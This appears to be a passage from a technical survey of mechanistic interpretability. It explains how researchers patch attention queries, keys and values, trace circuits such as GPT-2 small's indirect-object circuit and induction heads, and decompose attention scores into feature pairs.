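Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, applied both methods to the same transfer of information. They studied Laya, a 28-layer encoder with 421 million parameters that chooses between options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Each option has a short name and a description, with a marker token in front. The model computes a score at each marker and picks the option with the highest score.

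The description is supposed to define the option, but Laya often relies on the name. To measure this, Khan and colleagues moved every name to another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the correct name but the wrong description. A version they had fine-tuned did this on 66.9% of 320 questions.

Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced the shortcut to 16.2%. When the names were in their proper places, the same block hardly changed accuracy (90.0% instead of 90.3%), because the descriptions were enough. Blocking other edges as controls, including those from markers to the question, the text and the other options, changed the shortcut by at most 5.9 points in any window of four layers. Blocking the edges from markers to descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the shortcut to 86.2%, so the names and descriptions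 compete.

For the patching experiment, the clean run had the original names and the corrupted run had the moved ones. Khan and colleagues restored either the markers or the names and measured how much of the correct option's lead came back. These are the results for questions about departments and topics:

| Restored after layer | 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
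| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The effect fades at the names while it appears at the markers, with the largest change at layer 16. On the other two types of question, layer 16 was also the first layer where restoring the markers recovered more than half of the lead. Single-layer knockouts are consistent with this, since blocking the name edges in layer 16 alone lowered the shortcut by 41.2 points, more than in any other layer. The two rows add up to 1.23 after layer 13. They don't have to add up to 1, because each number comes from a separate experiment.

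When Khan and colleagues knocked out all attention from descriptions to names, in every layer, the shortcut didn't weaken. This rules out a route that would also fit the grid, in which information moves from the names to the descriptions and then to the markers.

Restoring a vector can have little effect even when the vector contains the relevant information. A simple classifier could identify an option's name from its marker's vector with at least 90% accuracy as early as layer 0. But restoring the markers had almost no effect before layer 13, because attention in later layers still brought information from the moved names into them.

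The transfer is spread over many heads. When Khan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, no single replacement changed the shortcut by more than 8.8 points. How strongly a head attended to the names didn't predict its effect (a rank correlation of 0.01 over 448 heads).

In a version trained with shuffled names, the shortcut occurred on only 11.2% of questions. Blocking the edges from markers to descriptions in layers 14 to 17 brought it back up to 55.9%. This version still reads the names, but the descriptions normally outweigh them. All of these questions are synthetic and all the versions share one architecture, so the layer numbers may not apply to other models.

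Khan and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions before running the experiments, and 9 of the 12 they could score failed. They correctly predicted that restored markers would take effect between layers 10 and 16. They also predicted that information would move from the names to the markers in layers 0 to 7, but blocking attention from the markers to the names in those layers changed the shortcut by at most 0.6 points. They expected ten heads to account for at least half of the heads' summed effect, but the top ten accounted for 29%.

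## Isolating one connection by patching its query, key or value

Patching a whole head or a whole position changes many attention edges at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patches each head of GPT-2 small at the final token of sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, account for most of the recovered logit difference. But the patch replaces each head's entire output, which is a sum over all the positions the head reads from. It may restore the answer because the head copies something different from "Mary" or because it reads less from "John". Patching the whole residual stream at "to" is even less specific.

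The query at the destination and the key and value at the source determine what an edge adds to the destination. Replacing these vectors one at a time separates changes in where the head attends from changes in what it copies.

### Three narrower patches

A *value patch* replaces the source's value and keeps all the attention weights. If the source has weight $a$ and its content changes from $v$ to $v'$, the head's output changes from $o$ to

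$$o' = o + a\,(v' - v)$$

A *key patch* replaces the source's key and keeps the query and all the values. This changes the score of one edge, and the softmax then rescales the whole row. If the source's weight changes from $a$ to $a'$, the other sources keep their proportions to one another, and the output changes by

$$o' - o = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a}\,(v - o)$$

Setting $a'$ to 0 gives the formula for a knockout, which is the extreme case of a key patch.

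A *query patch* replaces the query at the destination position. This can change every attention score in that position's row by a different amount, so the patch tests how the query affects where the head attends, but it can't isolate the effect of a single source position.

In the earlier example with three sources, the head adds 1.3 to the answer's logit. The table shows what happens when we patch source A, and then the query:

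| Patch | Weights on A, B, C | Contents of A, B, C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 0, 1 | 1.3 |
| Value of A | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.5 |
| Key of A | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.6 |
| Key and value of A | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Query | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.9 |

The value patch lowers the output by 1.8, which is A's weight times the change in its content. The key patch lowers it by 0.7, because A's contribution falls from 1.2 to 0.4 while C's weight doubles, raising its contribution from 0.1 to 0.2. Patching both lowers the output by 1.3, much less than 2.5, the sum of the separate effects, because the key patch reduces the weight on A's new content of −1 to 0.2. The effects of a key patch and a value patch therefore can't be treated as shares of a total effect.

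Patching a key can affect the prediction even when the source token is the same in both runs. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) uses prompts of the form "A B … C D … A", where the right continuation is "B". It changes the token before "B" and then restores individual vectors. Restoring the key at "B" recovers much more of the logit difference than restoring the value there, the query, or a key at another position. The value can still supply "B", but the information that "B" followed "A" is in the key.

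In each head, a source position has one key and one value, which all later positions read. Overwriting them changes its connections to all those positions, so isolating one connection also requires limiting which positions read the new vectors. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) supplies replacement keys and values only to the positions that produce the output. Those positions keep their own queries, and all other positions still read the original vectors.

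### Path patching in four runs

A query, key or value is computed from a residual stream to which many earlier components have written. To find out which earlier head supplied the information, Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*. It tests the route from one head, the sender, to a receiver, which can be the query, key or value of a later head or the final residual stream. The method takes four runs:

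1. The model processes a changed prompt, and the researcher saves the output of every head.
2. The model processes the original prompt, and the researcher again saves the output of every head.
3. The model processes the original prompt again. The researcher gives the sender its output from the changed prompt and freezes all other heads at their original outputs. MLPs and layer normalization respond as usual. The researcher saves the vector that the receiver would now have.
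4. The model processes the original prompt once more with only the receiver replaced by the saved vector. Everything after the receiver responds, and the researcher measures the change in the logit difference.

The third run freezes the other heads, so the sender's change can reach the receiver only along the residual stream, either straight or through MLPs. In the fourth run, the receiver's change can reach the output by any route. If the receiver is the final residual stream at "to", the result is the sender's direct effect.

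The method tests an attention edge when the receiver is a key or value at an earlier position. Suppose the sender writes at the second "John", and a later head attending from "to" reads a value at that "John". If patching the path from the sender into that value lowers the logit difference, then something the sender wrote moves along the edge from "John" to "to". A path into a query stays within one position and shows what influences where the later head attends.

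Wang and colleagues used changed prompts with the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. The experiments are therefore a form of noising, and a large drop in the logit difference marks an important route. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A receiver in layer 9 has 108 possible senders in earlier layers. Each sender needs its own third and fourth run, so larger searches often estimate the effects from gradients.

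### Testing a set of routes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version of path patching gives every route its own copy of the input, so researchers can test any set of routes at once. They choose the routes they think matter and feed a different input into all the others. If the output hardly changes, the chosen routes are sufficient to produce it.

This was tested on a two-layer transformer without MLPs, with separate claims about the value, key and query of its two induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. A claim scores 0% if it does no better than the claim that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% if the model's loss on every token stays the same.

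| Part of the induction heads | Simplest claim about its input | Score | Score of a refined claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Only the token at the source, read directly | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | Only the token at the destination, read directly | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | Only the output of one previous-token head | 53.3% | 55.8% |

Under the refined claims about the value and query, the first-layer heads can also process the same token. Under the refined claim about the key, all first-layer heads can contribute, but they receive only the token before the source token. This helped little, apparently because the keys also depend on tokens further back.

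The three simplest claims together scored only 28.2%. The score rose to 73.5% when the combined claim let the queries and keys use up to three recent tokens and let one induction head also favour tokens that are generally likely to recur. Testing the parts separately showed that the textbook description is more accurate about what these heads copy than about how they select a source.

A claim can score high even if it leaves out some of the routes the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. Any majority determines the result, so a claim that includes only that majority would score 100%.

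### The indirect-object circuit, position by position

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They started from the output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for heads that affect those they had already found. In the order in which the model computes them, the main steps are:

| Heads | Edge | What the edge carries | Receiver in the path patch |
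|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (L2H2, L4H11) | First "John" to "went" | "The previous token was John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token heads (L0H1, L3H0) | First "John" to second "John" | Where the first "John" is | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads (L5H5, L6H9) | "went" to second "John" | Where the first "John" is | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
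| S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10) | Second "John" to "to" | Which name and place to avoid | Queries of the name movers |
| Name movers (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0) | "Mary" to "to" | The name "Mary" | Final residual stream |

The previous-token heads write information at "went" that the induction heads later use in their keys. L2H2 and L4H11 were the main heads that supported the answer through these keys. They also had the highest average attention to the preceding token of all 144 heads on random tokens.

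Two pairs of heads detect the repetition at the second "John". The duplicate-token heads read from the first "John", and the induction heads read from "went", the token after it. Wang and colleagues found all four heads by patching paths into the values that the S-inhibition heads read from the second "John". Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' queries had no significant effect. Patching paths into their keys revealed three more heads, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, which have less clear attention patterns and may strengthen the same signal.

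These edges mainly carry a pointer to the first "John" rather than the name itself, which the second "John" already has. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the first two names were swapped. The logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as when they altered the position signal in the S-inhibition heads themselves. With outputs from sentences that had different names in the same places, it dropped less than 8% as much.

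The S-inhibition heads at "to" give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51 and copy this pointer from it. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four heads into the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its place. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that altered one or both. These are the resulting logit differences, where a positive number favours "Mary":

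| Name signal | Original place | Swapped place |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped names | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these six numbers with an average error of about 7% of the original logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or swapped name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The position seems to be relative, such as the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because taking the outputs from sentences with a longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.56 before and 3.57 after).

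The name movers then read from "Mary" and copy the name. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. The evidence for this last connection is less direct than for the others because Wang and colleagues didn't patch the name movers' keys or values. They showed by path patching that the heads affect the output directly and that their queries matter. They inferred what the values carry from the heads' weights, and argued that the key at "Mary" can't contain much about the task because the name comes so early.

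### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that lower the logit of "Mary" and others that copy names mainly when the name movers are switched off. Counting each head only at the position where it is active, the circuit makes up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads' outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names, the average logit difference stayed within 13% of the full model's.

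The MLPs stayed intact in that test. Switching off every MLP after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model can't do the task with attention alone. If an MLP changes the sender's signal on the way to the receiver, path patching also attributes that change to the sender. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between positions, but not what happens to it within each position.

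If the model avoids whichever name appears twice, as this account holds, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors.

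In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found further evidence in the weights. They split each head's output-value matrix into 64 components, each of which writes along a single direction of the residual stream. In every S-inhibition head, one or two components matched the query-key matrix of the name mover L9H9 far better than the rest. Deleting the best-matching component usually reduced L9H9's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" by 7 to 14%, although L7H3 was an exception.

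They then replaced the whole output of L8H10 with a vector along one such direction. Moving along it one way shifted L9H9's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way shifted it away from the second, regardless of what the names were. A signal about position can therefore fit in one dimension. The signal from the duplicate-token head L3H0 to the S-inhibition heads' values needed two. They found no similarly low-dimensional channel from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads.

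### The same heads in other tasks and models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the circuit again in GPT-2 medium, with the same types of heads. They also traced the circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of three coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. For each task, they took the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) were in both.

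The two circuits differ mainly in the signal that reaches the queries of the name movers. In the sentence about Mary and John, this signal directs their attention away from one of the names. In the colour task, other heads read from the question and supply a positive signal for the right object. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about chance for three colours. Adjusting four heads so that the colour circuit worked more like the indirect-object circuit raised accuracy to 93.7%.

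Circuits in larger models can involve many more heads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) applies path patching to prompts that list which object is in which box. It finds four groups of 45, 26, 25 and 10 heads in CodeLlama-13B. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) patches paths into queries and values separately for the same kind of task. It again finds heads that steer other heads at the final position, this time towards the right object.

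All these studies average over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead starts from one head's attention between two positions in a single prompt and traces it back to the earlier components that caused it.

### Queries, keys and values in a vision-language model

The most complete set of separate patches comes from Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which represents an image as tokens that come before the question. Each image was a strip of four panels, each showing a shape with a letter inside. The prompt contained a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" and ended with "Answer:", so the model predicted the answer at the colon.

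They copied vectors from a donor run into a recipient run, with pairs designed so that the new answer reveals what the patch moved. Here is an example with invented letters:

| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Asked for | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | circle, W | square, X | star, Y | heart, Z | heart | Z |
| Recipient | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, D | star | A |

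The recipient's answer after a patch shows what the patch moved. B means the donor's request for the heart, and C means the donor's layout, in which the star is in panel 3. D means a pointer to panel 4, which the model then uses to read the recipient's own image. Z would mean a copy of the donor's finished answer, and W means the donor's letter from the panel that the model reads in the recipient run.

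The researchers ranked all 1,152 heads on one set of pairs, chose how many to patch on a second, and measured the results on 500 further pairs. They found three groups of heads that act one after another:

| Heads | Edge | Query patch | Key patch | Value patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads | Image to the shape word | Request moves (81.0%) | Layout moves (83.1%) | No change (95.4%) |
| Relay heads | Question to the colon | No change (86.9%) | No change (99.2%) | Pointer moves (87.5%) |
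| Gaze heads | Image to the colon | Pointer moves (74.0%) | No change (93.2%) | Donor's letter appears (93.7%) |

The *binding heads* work at the shape word, "star". Their queries hold the shape to look for, and the keys of the image tokens hold the shape in each panel. The query and key patches each used the eight heads that responded most, nearly all of them binding heads. Patching these queries and keys together moved the pointer in 95.0% of cases.

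Patching the values of the binding heads changed almost nothing, even though their edges do carry information. A value patch can only reveal information that differs between the two runs. The recipient kept its own queries and keys, so it still selected panel 1, and the donor's value for panel 1 encodes the same location as the recipient's. Patching the whole output of the 16 binding heads does change the selected panel, and it moved the pointer in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers.

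The 16 *relay heads* bring the pointer to the colon, and they get it mainly from the shape word. Patching in the donor's value at one source position at a time moved the pointer in 47.3% of cases for the shape word, 9.9% for the question mark and at most 0.2% for any other position.

To confirm that this is the pointer from the binding heads, Gandikota and colleagues patched only the binding heads' outputs in one run, then had the relay heads in an unedited run read their values from the patched run. The answer changed to the panel in the pointer in 89.0% of cases. When they kept the binding patch but gave the relay heads their original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. Like path patching, this method connects two groups of heads through a single type of input.

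At the colon, the 32 *gaze heads* use the pointer in their queries and copy the letter through their values. Their keys identify panels by place, so swapping keys between two strips with the same panel layout makes little difference. When the researchers patched a new pointer into the binding heads but held the gaze heads' queries fixed, the model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases. However, blocking the gaze heads' attention to the image left 88.2% of answers correct, because other positions had already received the letter.

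The separation isn't perfect, because in 8.1% of cases the query patch on the binding heads moved the pointer instead of the request. The pointer forms while these heads are running, so the later heads' queries already contain part of it.

### Keeping track of a list

When several panels contain the shape, the model lists their letters from left to right, so after each letter it has to find the next panel. Gandikota and colleagues tested how it does this by patching keys. When the model had just written a letter from panel 3, for example, they had the binding heads at that letter read keys from an image in which the same letter was in panel 4. The model then skipped panel 4, which it had not yet listed, in 84.2% of cases, compared with none when they patched random heads. So the binding heads also match each written letter to its panel.

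The comma after the letter turns this location into a record of progress, which could be a count of answers, a set of finished panels or a place in the image. To find out which, the researchers copied the comma's residual stream from a run that had listed panels 2 and 4 into a run that had listed nothing and had matches in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. The second run should continue with panel 3 if the record is a count, panel 1 if it is a set, and panel 6 if it is a place, meaning "finished up to panel 4". When they copied the vector at layer 20, the run continued with panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. In the middle layers, the same vector had acted like a count.

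When the researchers blocked the comma's connection to the last letter, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8% of cases. Binding, relay and gaze heads appeared in every version of the model from 2 to 32 billion parameters, but the record of progress was clean only in the 8B and 32B versions.

### Keys and values shared between heads

In GPT-2, every head has its own keys and values. *HydraHead* (2026) notes that most current language models instead use *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads with separate queries share one set of keys and values. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 query heads per layer and eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that changing a shared key alters the attention patterns of every head in the group. The heads respond differently because each compares the new key with its own query. Patching a stored key in Qwen3-VL-8B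 therefore tests four edges between the same two positions at once.

Gandikota and colleagues avoided this by recomputing one head's scores with the donor's keys while the other three heads kept the original keys. Their value patch also changes only one head's output. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) more simply patches the output of each query head, which is never shared. This isolates the head but doesn't separate the effect of where it attends from the effect of what it copies.

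The same problem arises when researchers copy weights instead of vectors. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied parts of a fine-tuned model into its base model to find out which parts are responsible for following instructions. They replaced only the query and output weights of each attention head, because several heads may share the same key and value weights. This leaves out any ability that training stored in the shared weights.

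### Keys that contain their position

Rotary position encoding creates a second difficulty. As *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) explains, it rotates successive pairs of entries in each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score before scaling is

$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot R_{j-i}\, k_j$$

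so position enters the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

Models normally store keys after this rotation and read them later without rotating them again, as *WUSH-KV* (2026) describes. A key copied from the store therefore still encodes its old position. For example, if a pair of entries turns by 0.3 radians per position and the unrotated query and key are both (1, 0), the score between a destination at position 10 and a source at position 9 is cos(0.3) = 0.96. If we overwrite that source's key with one stored at position 5 that was identical before rotation, the score drops to cos(1.5) = 0.07, so the patch changes the attention weight even though the key's content is the same.

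Gandikota and colleagues avoided the problem by using prompts of equal length that align token by token, so they copied every vector into the same position it came from. If the positions differ, the researcher has to copy the key or query before the rotation and let the model rotate it for its new position. The model doesn't rotate values, so patching them doesn't introduce this error.

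## Why a head reads from one position and not another

Patching shows that the name movers at "to" copy "Mary" and that their choice depends on their queries, but not why those queries match the key at "Mary" better than the key at "John". In GPT-2 small, a query or key has 64 entries, and replacing it changes everything it encodes at once. To explain why a head reads from one position and not another, a researcher has to find which properties of the two positions produced the high score. Researchers understand this best for induction heads.

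### How an induction head finds its source

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token (*prefix matching*), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (*copying*). Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The standard mechanism has four steps:

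1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Sally" reads from "Aunt" and writes "the previous token was Aunt" into the residual stream at "Sally".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's key matrix picks up this label, so the key at "Sally" stands for "Aunt".
3. At the second "Aunt", the head's query stands for the current token, which is also "Aunt". Query and key match, and the edge from "Sally" gets a high score.
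4. The head's value and output matrices copy "Sally" to the second "Aunt" and raise its logit there.

The identity of the source token hardly affects the score, so the rule also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. The mechanism needs two attention layers because the second head's key depends on the first head's output, an arrangement called *K-composition*. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of another version in GPT-2. In this version, an earlier head at the second "Aunt" copies the position vector of the first "Aunt", and the induction head's query shifts that position forward by one.

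Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of log-probability) to about 0.4 in models with at least two layers. Induction heads formed in these models during the same period. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning hardly improved. After the change, models were better at predicting repeated names in the opening of *Harry Potter* but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until that point in the text.

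The timing alone could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. To test this, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \lambda k_j + (1-\lambda)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. This change makes the previous-token head unnecessary, so a single layer should be enough. One-layer models did acquire in-context learning with the change, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models without MLPs, switching off heads showed that nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not switch off heads in their largest models, and they describe their evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in those models as correlational.

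Later experiments removed these heads from bigger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences without their induction heads. A 3-billion-parameter model's performance also dropped sharply but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests the first step of the mechanism by removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B. The model's accuracy on an induction task fell from 4.05% to zero, compared with 4.40% after removing random heads. This is weak evidence because accuracy was so low to begin with, and because removing random heads from another model, OLMoE, also lowered accuracy, from 4.80% to 1.30%.

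Some induction heads match more than identical tokens, including similarities that are not visible in the tokens themselves. Olsson and colleagues found one in a 13-billion-parameter model. As the model reads a German sentence, this head attends to the word that should come next in the sentence's English and French versions. Another head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it gave on average about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type as the current one.

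### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues developed a method for finding out what a query and a key match on. They first train a *sparse autoencoder* on the residual stream of each layer. This is a small auxiliary network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. At a destination $i$ and a source $j$, the vectors become

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_m a_m f_m + b + e_i \qquad \tilde{x}_j = \sum_n c_n f_n + b + e_j$$

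Here the $f$ are the features' directions, $a_m$ and $c_n$ are their strengths at the two positions, $b$ is a constant bias, and $e$ is the error that the dictionary leaves. An attention score is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors separately. Multiplying out therefore turns it into a sum (before the division by $\sqrt{d}$):

$$\tilde{x}_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, \tilde{x}_j = \sum_m \sum_n a_m c_n \left(f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n\right) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } e$$

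Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the destination with one at the source. The part in brackets depends only on the model's weights, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats it as the potential of the two features to attract attention. The prompt determines how strongly each feature is active. If 50 features are active at each position, the score has 2,500 terms, which the paper sorts by size.

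To find out which heads to examine before reading these lists, the researchers use an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the active features with links that show how much each contributes to later ones. Their earlier graphs treated the attention weights as given, so the graph for the prompt about Aunt Sally linked "Sally" in the text to "Sally" in the output but could not show why the model attended to that name.

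The new graphs link features only between adjacent layers, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. A link from feature $s$ at the source to feature $t$ at the destination has a part that runs through attention, and this part is a sum over the heads in the layer:

$$\sum_h a_s a_t \left(f_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h f_s\right) A_{ij}^h$$

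Each term is a *head loading*, the share of the link that one head carries.

### What attracted attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads with high loadings combined two rules, one favouring any name and another favouring names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested the second rule by scaling the feature "name of aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only where it entered the attention scores of the chosen heads. When they scaled it down far enough, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

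They had to steer roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

The label on "Sally" came from heads that read from the first "Aunt". Their scores depended mainly on a match between "first name" features at "Sally" and "title preceding a name" features at "Aunt", which also respond to words like "Mr.". So this previous-token step also uses the tokens' content. The analysis left out positional information, which must matter when a text contains several titles and names.

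One attention score can contain several independent matches. For example, after "Aunt Mary Sue" has appeared, a second "Aunt Mary" leads the model to predict "Sue". "Mary" features at the destination matched "token after Mary" features at the source, and aunt-or-uncle features at the two positions also matched each other. The cross terms between the two kinds of feature were weak.

The same method explains how Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* with "grand". A few heads turn features for "small" into features for "large", and "opposite" features at the destination help direct their attention. Inhibiting the "opposite" features made the model predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features at the source had a similar but smaller effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a few heads whose value and output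 matrices turn "large" features into "small" ones.

To answer a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the model has to attend to option B, "1945". The heads that did this matched "correct answer" features at that option with features at the destination that indicate the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The constant bias in the query also increased attention to correct answers, so these heads tend to read from them in any context. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to option A or C, the model's answer changed. They could trace the feature back to "1945" and to the words about the end of the war, but dictionary errors prevented them from tracing the rest of the computation.

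When the researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found two groups of heads that check the match directly. They had expected a similar two-step process, in which the model first works out the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question. At the colour word, a match between "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention scores of "concordance heads" and lowers those of "discordance heads". The word "red" has the opposite effects. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both groups shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

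These cases come from a few prompts in one model. The interventions show that the named features affect attention, but a list of large terms may still be incomplete. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that a score can depend on the balance of many positive and negative pairs.

### From scores to attention weights

Explaining a score doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all the sources. Suppose a head can attend to "Sally" or "sad". One pair of features adds 4 to both scores, and a second pair adds 2 to the score of "Sally" alone. "Sally" then has a score of 6 and "sad" a score of 4, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The first pair contributes most to the score of "Sally", but removing it from both scores changes neither weight. Removing the second pair reduces the weight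 on "Sally" to 0.5. Kamath and colleagues can compare the lists of contributions for different sources by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the terms that determine which source gets more weight.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a method, ACC++, that works with the attention weight itself. It also replaces the trained dictionary with directions taken from the head's own weights. A singular value decomposition writes the query-key matrix as

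$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each $u_k$ is a direction at the destination, each $v_k$ is the matching direction at the source, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the match. In GPT-2 small, a head has at most 64 such pairs. ACC++ splits the residual stream into the embedding and the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, and it treats each component's output along one direction as a separate *signal*. It removes the most important signals one at a time, recomputing all the head's weights at that destination, until the weight on the chosen source falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that produced the signals gives a circuit for a single prompt, without a run on a corrupted prompt.

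The method assumes that these directions correspond to meaningful features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that, in a toy model, attention splits into a few strong terms only when the two positions contain features relevant to the head. In Pythia, the splits generally became sparser during training. The idea goes back to *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024), which traced signals between heads in the indirect-object task. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) used a different statistical method to find interpretable low-dimensional subspaces in queries and keys.

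The circuits become much smaller when the method uses the attention weight instead of a linear stand-in for it and defines signals more narrowly. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average circuit shrank from 639 connections with the previous version of the method to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most signals used a single direction.

The circuits also differ with the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer, "Kelly", is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the "second item in a parallel pair", and the S-inhibition head L8H6 writes the same property at "to". The name mover L9H9 then attends to "Kelly" because the properties at the two positions match. When the answer is the first name, like "Mary" in our example, L9H9 uses more general cues about parallel structure. In Pythia-160M,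 the circuits varied more with the wording than with the order of the names.

A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals. In a second test, a signal counted as interpretable if a judge model accepted its description more often for texts that strongly activate the signal than for random texts. This was true of 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test only separates a recognisable pattern from noise, so a signal can pass with a vague description. ACC++ also doesn't trace signals back through MLPs, so it can't explain the origin of a signal that an MLP writes.

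### Attention spread across several heads

All these methods explain one head at a time, but a head may not be the natural unit. The *attention superposition* hypothesis is that a model has more attention behaviours than heads, so it spreads one behaviour over several heads and stores parts of several behaviours in the same head. If so, the scores of any single head would mix unrelated computations.

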